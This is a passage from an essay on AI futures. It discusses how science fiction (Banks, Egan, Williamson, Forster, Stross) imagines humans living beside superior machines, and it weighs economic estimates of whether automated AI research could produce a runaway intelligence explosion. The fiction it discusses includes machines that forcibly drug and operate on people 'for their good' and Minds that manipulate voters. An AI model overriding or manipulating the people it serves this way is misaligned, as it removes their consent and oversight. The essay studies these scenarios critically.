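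Most of the essays focus on economics and the political power that goes with it, and less on incomprehension as a loss in its own right, perhaps because people could be very comfortable without understanding. Chiang makes a good case that the loss would still matter. Cheap medicine and free housing would be poor compensation for people who wanted to discover how the world works and could never do so again.

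Departure is the form the essays discuss least. A mind that has gone away doesn't compete for land or jobs, but its departure can do harm if people depend on it by the time it leaves. Golem only gave lectures, so people could carry on without it. If a similar machine had been running hospitals and power stations for thirty years, its silence could kill millions. Kaczynski warned that people would become unable to switch their machines off, while Lem's story suggests the opposite danger, that the machines might stop working for people who could no longer manage without them.

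Indifference is the most dangerous of the four because it leaves people with little to bargain with. An employer who wants cheaper workers can be bargained with, and a hostile power might accept a deal, but the Offspring want nothing that people can offer. Watts's aliens are a worse case because they have never felt anything, so somebody else's suffering can't move them. People would then need either machines that cared about them from the beginning or some way to protect the sunlight and land they depend on.

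## Science fiction in which people keep a place, and what stories can prove

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined superior minds that look after people. His Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe a galactic civilisation of about thirty trillion people. Vast AI systems called Minds run its starships and most of its artificial worlds. Nobody has to work, and people usually live for 350 to 400 years. According to Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025), the Culture is by far the most common answer people give when they try to describe a good future with AI.

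### Why the Minds keep people

The Minds don't need human labour. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) described the status of people aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". People are protected mainly by what the Minds want. The Culture's AI systems design their successors to want to live, gain experience and understand things. Banks thought such minds might well agree to help the civilisation that made them. He also thought they would find it boring to fill the galaxy with copies of themselves, because a uniform universe would leave them nothing to discover.

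Housing people also takes little matter. Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, enormous rings that spin to produce gravity. Banks estimated that the matter in one Earth-sized planet could make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for up to 50 billion people. Together they would hold up to 75 trillion, so less than half an Earth would house the whole Culture. The Vile Offspring in Stross's *Accelerando* could have been as generous, but they wanted all the matter they could reach.

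Bostrom feared that minds with limited appetites would lose out to minds with unlimited ones. Banks expected the opposite. He thought machines that only copied themselves would be too single-minded to last long against cleverer beings, who would alter the machines' software and make friends with them. The cleverer beings might manage this if they came first and stayed ahead, but it would be harder against rivals that already controlled most of the galaxy. Banks also didn't explain how engineers gave the first Minds their good intentions, which is the hardest part of building a Culture.

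### Citizens or pets

Formally, people in the Culture have a great deal of power. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. A single AI system, the Hub, usually runs each Orbital, so the people on a full one could outvote it by 50 billion to one. But the Hub usually carries out the decision. It also runs the Orbital's communications and serves as its library, so a Hub that wanted a particular result could influence what voters read. Votes count for less on starships, where Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests.

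The Culture's citizens voted on whether to fight a long war against the Idirans, a religious empire. The losing minority declared itself neutral and split off, with millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. Otherwise, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Culture*, the novels show few biological beings taking part in high-level decisions, and some characters wonder how much of the democracy is a sham. The critic David Pattie, quoted in Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, observes that the Minds conduct the main plot of *Excession* (1996) over the humans' heads.

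Another critic, in *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, suspects that the Minds manipulate the whole population. Even Gurgeh, the competitive misfit who is the main character of *The Player of Games* (1988), shares nearly all his society's values, and the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs a sociopath. Good education and the absence of poverty might also explain these shared values. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart, because a skilfully manipulated population would look much like a contented one.

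"Pets" is still too simple a description. Unlike pets, Culture citizens can vote, refuse treatment and decide to live elsewhere, although those who leave for good lose access to the Culture's technology. But they would have no way to take back control if the Minds ever changed. Their rights are real but depend on the Minds, like the rights of people ruled by an all-powerful king who has always respected elections.

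Banks also worried that people would feel useless. The Culture's Contact section helps less fortunate civilisations, which lets ordinary citizens feel useful at second hand. That may not satisfy everyone. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an outsider mocks people who live in paradise and then recreate the dangers their ancestors spent ages trying to escape. But plenty of people climb mountains today without thinking their lives are empty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he writes that he enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster even though somebody else is much better at it.

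### Separate ways of life in *Diaspora*

Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) begins about a thousand years from now, when humanity has divided into three main groups. "Fleshers" are biological people, many of them genetically altered. "Gleisners" are software minds in robot bodies who value staying in contact with the physical world. "Citizens" live as software inside well-protected computers called polises, and can think roughly 800 times as fast as fleshers. At that speed, a one-minute pause in a conversation with a flesher feels like 13 hours.

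The groups live in peace largely because they don't want the same things. Gleisners live mostly in space, fleshers have the Earth's surface, and a polis takes up little room. The citizens could copy themselves until they ran out of resources, as Hanson's emulations do, but they don't want to. Like Banks, Egan makes coexistence possible by writing powerful minds that want little.

Living apart becomes dangerous when two neutron stars collide and send a burst of radiation towards Earth. Two citizens borrow robot bodies, warn the fleshers and offer to copy them into the polises. The citizens are well-meaning and correct, but they have had so little contact with the fleshers that few trust them. Many suspect a trick and refuse, and the burst then ruins the atmosphere and the crops. An agreement to leave people alone could therefore protect them from competition but also deprive them of help they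 need.

Egan also doubts that any mind could be beyond human understanding in principle. He has argued in interviews that people crossed a threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning. He compares people to computers, because even a slow computer can run any program a fast one can, given enough time and memory. In *Diaspora*, citizens think faster and can edit their own minds, but they still have to learn mathematics step by step.

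Egan's argument is a good reply to Lem, whose machine described levels of mind that can't communicate with each other, but it offers less comfort in practice. It suggests that people could grasp a greater mind's ideas with enough time and patient teaching, but not that they could keep up. An ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, and a person working through them by hand at one per second would need more than sixty years to reproduce one second of its work. The person could also get every step right without understanding what the program was for.

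### Care that leaves people helpless

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in an American town with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They work free for customers who sign over all their property. They forbid driving, most sports and the use of ordinary tools, because these could injure someone. They count unhappiness as harm and treat it with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails, and after an operation he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes he invented them. The main character, Underhill, ends up sitting with his hands folded, assuring the robots that he is happy.

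The humanoids protect people without competing with them or wanting anything for themselves, but they don't let anyone refuse. In the Culture, by contrast, nothing is compulsory, and citizens may risk their lives for fun. A guarantee of safety and comfort would therefore be worth much less without a right to refuse the help.

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) has no superior mind. People live alone in underground rooms, where they press buttons and the Machine brings them food, music, a bath or a conversation with a distant friend. Nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When the music develops faults and the bath water starts to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to it. Eventually the equipment that repairs the Machine breaks down too, and almost everyone dies.

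Forster's people lose the ability to look after themselves long before they need it. Banks gave the Culture a safeguard against this kind of collapse by having each of its largest ships carry all of its knowledge and be able to do anything the rest of the Culture can. But the Minds hold that knowledge and ability, so if they all stopped working, most of the Culture's people would be in the same position as Forster's.

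### What AI researchers took from fiction

Research also influenced fiction. Good advised the director Stanley Kubrick on computers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In Clarke's novel of the same name, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically. Vinge worked in both research and fiction. The notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) match possible routes to a singularity with particular stories, and list *Accelerando* as an example of a slow takeoff.

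In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky describes how easily fiction can enter a serious argument. During a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone suggested that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to make people much more intelligent. Their evidence was that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

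Several leaders of AI companies cite Banks. Boucher and McAvan report in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the Culture series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI matches human abilities in general. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. According to The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025), the "neural lace" in Banks's novels directly inspired Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company.

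Neuralink is the clearest of these cases, because it is trying to build something specific from the books. The other examples show that these men admire Banks, but they might have built the same AI systems without reading him. Boucher and McAvan think science fiction serves mainly as a ready-made justification, since a promised utopia can make unemployment or weakened democracy seem acceptable. They don't think it determined what the companies did.

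Stross complained in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* (2023) that billionaires had mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. His complaint doesn't quite fit the Culture, which Banks clearly liked. But Banks was a socialist who wrote that a planned economy needs the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of its citizens in setting its goals. A company that built superhuman AI and kept control of it would leave out that participation.

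### What a story can establish

Amodei's use of Banks illustrates the fallacy Yudkowsky described. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh travels to a brutal empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated game, in which players' strategies reflect their values. He beats the emperor. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a game designed by a ruthless society. But Gurgeh wins because Banks decided he would, and the opposite ending would not have made cruelty any more likely to succeed in the real world. Even within the novel, values aren't the whole explanation, because the Minds manipulate Gurgeh into competing and a disguised drone protects him from a lethal shot.

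Amodei also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the novel. He thinks many small decisions in favour of fairness and cooperation build on one another, while destructive impulses often don't, and people can test that against history. He says in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule against bringing in science fiction, but defends the genre as one of the few sources of "expansive thought experiments about the future".

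He uses fiction more safely in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he takes from it a question that is worth asking whether or not aliens exist. In the scene he recalls, an astronomer says that if she could ask aliens only one question, she would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a novelist can't say "I don't know". A forecaster can give a 30% chance to one outcome and 20% to another, but a novelist has to decide whether a character carries a sword or a crowbar. Each choice makes the complete story less likely. If a plot needs twenty independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all twenty is about 1%.

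Any one detailed story about the future is unlikely to come true, but the general outcome it describes can still be likely, because many different stories can lead to it. Treating a vivid story as a serious possibility before finding any evidence for it is also a mistake. A story with a hundred yes-or-no details is one of about 10³⁰ possible stories, so someone who starts by asking whether the future will resemble *The Matrix* ignores nearly all the alternatives.

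Stories are better at disproving claims that something can't happen. Williamson's story is a counterexample to the claim that machines can't seriously harm people as long as they obey an order to protect them. A single coherent counterexample is enough, however unlikely it is. A story can also expose an assumption that a summary would hide. A reader of Banks can see how much the plan "AI will do the work and people will enjoy themselves" depends on the Minds' character.

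A novelist can make an impossible world look coherent by leaving out the difficult part. The Culture, for example, relies on faster-than-light travel. Readers therefore have to check each step of a story, as they would with an argument in an essay.

### Stross against the premise of his own novel

Readers of *Accelerando* often assumed Stross believed in the singularity. He answered them in June 2011 with *Three arguments against the singularity*, which he summarised as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He admitted he couldn't prove a runaway impossible, but he expected neither a fast takeoff nor a slow one.

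Stross argued against superintelligence on the grounds that engineers would first have to build human-equivalent AI, which he thought unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of a body that evolved to survive, and much of what evolution produced would be useless in a machine. People want a car that understands directions but doesn't argue about the destination. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He also argued that turning off a conscious machine might be murder, so the law might restrict research into building one.

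His other two arguments concern mind uploading and the idea that people already live in a simulation. He thought uploading might be possible but would provoke enormous religious conflict, and that minds that evolved in bodies would cope badly without them. He also thought nobody inside a simulation could prove or disprove that they were in one.

Stross's argument about AI has aged badly in one respect. Today's systems beat most experts at some kinds of mathematics without having bodies or human drives, so a machine doesn't have to resemble a person to surpass people at something important. Like the humanoids, a system designed to serve can also cause trouble without wanting anything for itself. But Stross was right that companies would mostly want obedient assistants, and his essay is a useful warning against treating a novel as its author's forecast. His disbelief isn't strong evidence against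 an explosion, though, because it carries no more weight than the reasons he gives.

### What plots leave out

Writers also choose futures that make good stories. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct, because nobody would enjoy watching it. Most plots need characters whose choices matter and a conflict that lasts long enough to follow. So writers tend to favour long struggles and escapes over sudden defeat or dull, competent regulation that works. Banks had this problem with utopia, and he set many of his plots on the Culture's borders, where its secret agents interfere with other societies.

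Even many similar novels aren't much evidence. Stross points out that science fiction writers recycle each other's ideas to please audiences who already know what to expect. Ten novels that describe the same kind of machine count as only one guess if nine of the writers took the idea from the tenth.

Science fiction writers missed some of how AI has developed since 2022. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted in Willison (2023), knew of no novelist who had realised that millions of people would have almost free access to barely intelligent machines long before superintelligence arrived. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, scores well-known stories against the way AI actually developed. Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) comes first. It is about people who spend years teaching digital companions while the company that made them goes out of business.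 Yu gives it high marks for economics and human feedback but zero for research discoveries, the ability an intelligence explosion requires. He found no story from before 2017 in which widely used chatbots led to agents that made new mathematical discoveries within a few years.

Scores like these depend on one person's judgement, and the best of many guesses will look impressive partly by luck. The poor record doesn't make the stories worthless as thought experiments, but it is a good reason not to treat a favourite novelist as a prophet. Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, proposes using science fiction as a guide because no earlier invention could have replaced people altogether. He rejects the promise of effortless abundance and instead expects the messy, unintended consequences that a more realistic writer describes. He may be right, but he would need evidence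 from outside the novels to show it.

### Whether scenario forecasts share the fault

A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* has some of the same weaknesses as a novel. It has to follow particular people and companies through particular events, and a dramatic sequence is easier to remember than a range of dates. The story can't show how likely those events are, so Kokotajlo's estimate of the odds needs support from evidence about AI research.

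Readers can check a forecast against its dates, which they can't do with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. If a scenario puts an advance in a certain month and it doesn't happen, readers can lower their confidence in the scenario's assumptions.

Professional planners reduce the danger of relying on a single story by writing several. Schroeder (2011), in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, explains that they usually write four, often by crossing two uncertainties. The purpose is to prepare for surprises, not to predict the future. A set of four can still leave out what actually happens, and readers may wrongly assume that all four are equally likely, but writing several stories makes people consider futures they don't expect. Vinge did this with his own most famous idea in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, which sketches three futures in which superhuman machines never arrive.

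## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI labour grows

Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in industries other than AI. The quantity to estimate is r, the returns to research effort. Fully automated research can keep speeding up only if r is above 1.

### The method, and the case of computer chips

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb set out the usual method for measuring research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, measured as research spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. If effort rises and the growth rate doesn't, each researcher is achieving less. The eighteenfold fall in the chip industry's research productivity that Thorstad cites was calculated this way.

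The same figures give a value for r. While progress is steady, the extra effort is only just making up for the extra difficulty:

λ × growth of effort = β × growth of technology

Rearranging this gives

r = λ/β = growth of technology / growth of effort

Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings in transistor count, which makes r about 5. This is far above 1 even though ideas in the chip industry got much harder to find, so falling research productivity is not enough to rule out a runaway. However, Chan and colleagues note that this measure of effort includes equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower.

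### Three areas of AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing research effort with estimates of how quickly training had become more efficient. They measured effort by the number of papers in each area, which gives more weight to productive researchers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. Eth and Davidson had made a similar comparison using the number of researchers.

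The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. If the model is right, r has a 90% chance of being between 1.07 and 3.21 for language models, between 0.73 and 2.09 for the second area, and between 0.38 and 2.71 for the third.

The table shows what the ends of these intervals would mean under full automation, assuming β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

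| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 54% longer | 25 months |
| 0.73 | 21% longer | 9.5 months |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | 3.7 months |
| 2.09 | 53% shorter | 1 week |
| 2.71 | 69% shorter | 1 day |
| 3.21 | 78% shorter | 7 hours |

The estimates allow for progress that dwindles over several years and for progress so fast that r hardly matters, because nobody can train and test a major new system in seven hours. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, by a small margin.

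The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each area instead of a year-by-year record. They had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress. They also think their values for λ are unrealistically high, and hope only that the ratio of λ to β is sound. Chan and colleagues' 17-month timetable depends on both λ and β, not just their ratio, so it is less certain than r.

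Ho and Whitfill made another estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in the field roughly tripled. They guessed that computing power made up two-thirds of research costs and weighted it accordingly. With growth rates in natural logarithms, the sum is

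r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

So r for language models falls from 1.9 to just below 1 when the measure of effort changes from papers to OpenAI's resources. Neither measure is very good. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other areas, such as the residual connections in transformers, which owe much to computer vision. OpenAI's resources leave out the academic research it drew on. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. But methods that academics test on small systems may be of little use to a company training very large ones.

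### What pushes the estimates up or down

For a software-driven explosion, the most worrying bias in these estimates comes from the enormous growth in computing power during the years they cover. Some software gains depended on that growth. Transformers, for example, bring large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when it uses little. Attributing the whole gain to research makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

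Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T the computing power used for training. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

but suppose instead that

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability under either formula. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten under the usual formula but adds nothing under the other. If the other formula is right, even a highly capable automated laboratory would have to wait for more chips to make further progress.

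They also suggest why the problem may be milder in practice. Companies that expect more chips every year have reason to look for methods that work well with them. If the supply stopped growing, they would have reason to look instead for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Leaving out improvements made after pre-training, such as better reinforcement learning or agent software, creates a bias in the other direction. The next table uses estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected. It shows the value of r that each implies if research effort triples every year, roughly as fast as they think it has grown.

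| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training, small systems | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, the largest systems | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All software | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All software | 2.1 |

Depending on the estimate used, r ranges from well below 1 to well above it. The figure for small systems is probably too pessimistic, because an explosion would begin with today's very large stock of chips. The gap between the last two rows is harder to dismiss, since both are meant to cover all software.

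These figures also measure training efficiency instead of the cost of running AI researchers, which may be falling faster. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two. The true r is higher if extra intelligence is worth much more than extra copies. But Ho and Whitfill add that if research output should be measured as intelligence instead of efficiency, it has plausibly grown much more slowly, which would lower r.

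These errors may not all cancel out. The evidence suggests that r was near or above 1 while computing power was growing quickly. It is much weaker evidence of what r would be with the chips held constant, which is the value that a software-driven explosion depends on.

### The strength of the loop today

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also tested the partly automated research of 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it requires

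r × (research effort gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Past results suggest that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, which makes the last term in the condition about 6.5. To meet the condition, each extra point has to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that doubling the software's efficiency has to roughly double research effort.

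To see how far current systems are from this, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point:

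1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56

The loop was therefore a little more than half as strong as it needed to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

But 9% is an average, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. If the engineers became 1.5 times as productive over the first 11 points and were four times as productive as at the start by the end of the last five, the early points would have added less than 4% each and the recent ones about 20%, which is above the threshold. The result also depends heavily on r. If r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, and even the 9% average exceeds it.

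In a note for METR, two of the researchers who wrote the paper describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft. They say they are least certain about the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One experiment suggests that this link may weaken as companies buy more AI labour. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. If this is typical, a company that added millions of AI researchers could quickly exhaust the improvements they can find. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, and a more capable agent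 might find improvements that these agents missed.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the estimates of r above. All of them are based on the work of human researchers, so they apply to AI researchers only if research gets harder for both at a similar rate.

### A reproduction number for AI progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same contest with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

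R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a is 10%, χ is one half and σ is 4%, then R is 5/4, or 1.25, and the effects of the gain grow from one round to the next. If σ is 8% instead, R is about 0.6 and the effects die away.

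In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a runaway, and a loop whose R has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary acceleration. Feedback can also speed up progress a great deal while R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R never reaches 1, but feedback still cuts the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. In the most extreme scenario, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. R later falls below 1 again, because Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder near it.

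These dates aren't forecasts, and Burtsev gives no value of R for current systems, because nobody has measured a or χ.

His model does show why measurements at a single company could be misleading. Suppose each of two companies has an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and the benefit each gets from the other's advances adds 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. AI companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so the loop might sustain an acceleration across the industry even if it looks too weak inside Anthropic.

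### Why the answers differ

Naam finds a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues do. He calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and his chart for this claim links to their model. Their own figures imply it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

The gap could arise because research depends on computing power as well as engineers' labour. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. Other reports also put the productivity gain below fourfold. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive.

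| Engineers' productivity gain | Weight of their labour in research | Extra research effort per point | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All of it | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | One-third | 3% | 5 times |
| 2 times | One-third | 1.4% | 11 times |

The lower two rows come close to Naam's range without any change to the theory. They seem more realistic for early 2026 than the top row, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments. But all three rows describe people working with AI, so they can't show how strong the loop would be once AI systems carried out whole research projects.

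The underlying models are mostly consistent with each other. Burtsev's R and the product that Cunningham and colleagues calculate are both, in effect, r multiplied by the response of research effort to better software. Chan and colleagues assume that, under full automation, software twice as good provides twice as much labour, so the response is 1 and the product equals r. Someone could therefore accept that r is 1.5 for fully automated research and that today's loop is several times too weak. The dispute would then be about how soon AI can do the remaining work.

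Full automation might not remove the whole gap, though. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power keeps its two-thirds weight and its supply stays fixed, all their estimates of r would fall to about a third of their value. The highest would be about 0.6, which is too low for a runaway.

Some of the remaining confusion comes from definitions. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress in months or less. Even under this looser definition, Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven explosion. That seems too strict, because Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.9 still fits five years of progress into one, thanks to the initial jump.

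Naam still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He saw no signs of a runaway acceleration in September, before METR published the estimate of faster progress at Anthropic that Salvaggio describes. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's post, now doubts that AI safety debates should centre on an intelligence explosion (Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one.

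### Data that would narrow the range

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. No public figures exist for spending on running AI researchers, which may be changing r quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents accounted for an average of a tenth of research spending over that period, this growth alone would cut the estimate of r from 1 to about 0.6, unless software progress had sped up too.

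Outsiders also lack reliable figures for the computing power used to train models since 2024, so they can't tell how much of the recent improvement came from software and how much from chips. Better figures could show whether the yearly gain from software is closer to 3 times or 10 times, and therefore whether r is nearer 1 or 2.

A company could measure today's loop more directly by giving some research teams a new model while others kept the old one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so if r is 1, the teams with the newer model should get about 15% more research done. A difference that small would be hard to detect without many teams, and comparing models several points apart would be easier. The company would also have to count finished improvements rather than lines of code, which can increase without making the next model any better.

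Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much computing power limits what they discover. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and to measure how much software progress really comes from better data. Only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. Managers can misjudge this, but they weigh researchers against computing power whenever they set a budget. If most of them said that doubling the researchers alone would add little, the published estimates of r would be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

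## Whether computing power, waiting time and hard tasks would slow the loop

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers could still run short of chips for experiments. A training run could take three months regardless of the number of researchers, and the next step might require something that AI does badly. Any of these could hold back an intelligence explosion even if r is above 1.

### Computing power for experiments

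If the stock of chips stays fixed, only research labour can grow. How much the extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and research compute. Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully and dropping weak ideas before testing them. But if every good idea needs a large test, extra researchers only make the queue for chips longer.

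The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and computing power doesn't. It uses the same formula as the weak-links model, with labour and computing power equally important at the start.

| Increase in labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |
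| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

When σ is 0.5, a million times as much labour achieves hardly more than ten times as much.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out that if σ is above 1, fully automated software research accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

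They then estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to pay over that period. When a year's salary comes to buy twice as much computing power as before, a company that minimizes its costs will use about six times as much computing power per employee if σ is 2.58. If σ is close to 0, it will use about the same amount per employee as before, because neither input can replace the other.

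The companies did buy far more computing power per employee, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent a runaway.

In the other model, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If a company's research compute and its largest run both grow a hundredfold, it can run only as many of these experiments as before. Each calculation got cheaper, but the runs grew so quickly that the price of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as we would expect if extra staff couldn't replace them. With this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms don't remove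 the problem by themselves, because they make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline also depends on the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

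They describe the 0.89 as similar to their main result, but it is below the dividing line of 1 and their main result is above it. Even so, a value just below 1 is a much weaker barrier than 0. With the weights in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 16-fold, and no amount of extra labour could raise it more than around 300-fold. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, these figures fall to about 6-fold and 30-fold. Growth could never become infinite under such a limit, but years of progress could still happen in months.

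A lot therefore depends on what researchers can learn from small experiments. Developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these predictions. If AI researchers learned to rely on experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. But some methods, such as transformers, show their full advantage only in large runs, so small tests will sometimes mislead.

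A company could also shrink its largest training runs. Suppose it has four units of computing power and uses three to train its final system and one for research, which is enough for a third of an experiment as large as the final training run. If it reversed the split, it could run three experiments as large as the final run, though it would train its final system with only a third as much computing power.

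### Loops that take time

Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time to finish. In Solomonoff's 1985 calculation, computing speed becomes infinite after four years because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. According to Ord, Moravec later found that speed doesn't have to double each time to become infinite in a finite time. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast is not enough. The table shows how long a given number of generations would take if the first took two years.

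| Generations completed | Speed doubles each time | Speed grows as n² | Speed grows as n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 years | 3.1 years | 5.9 years |
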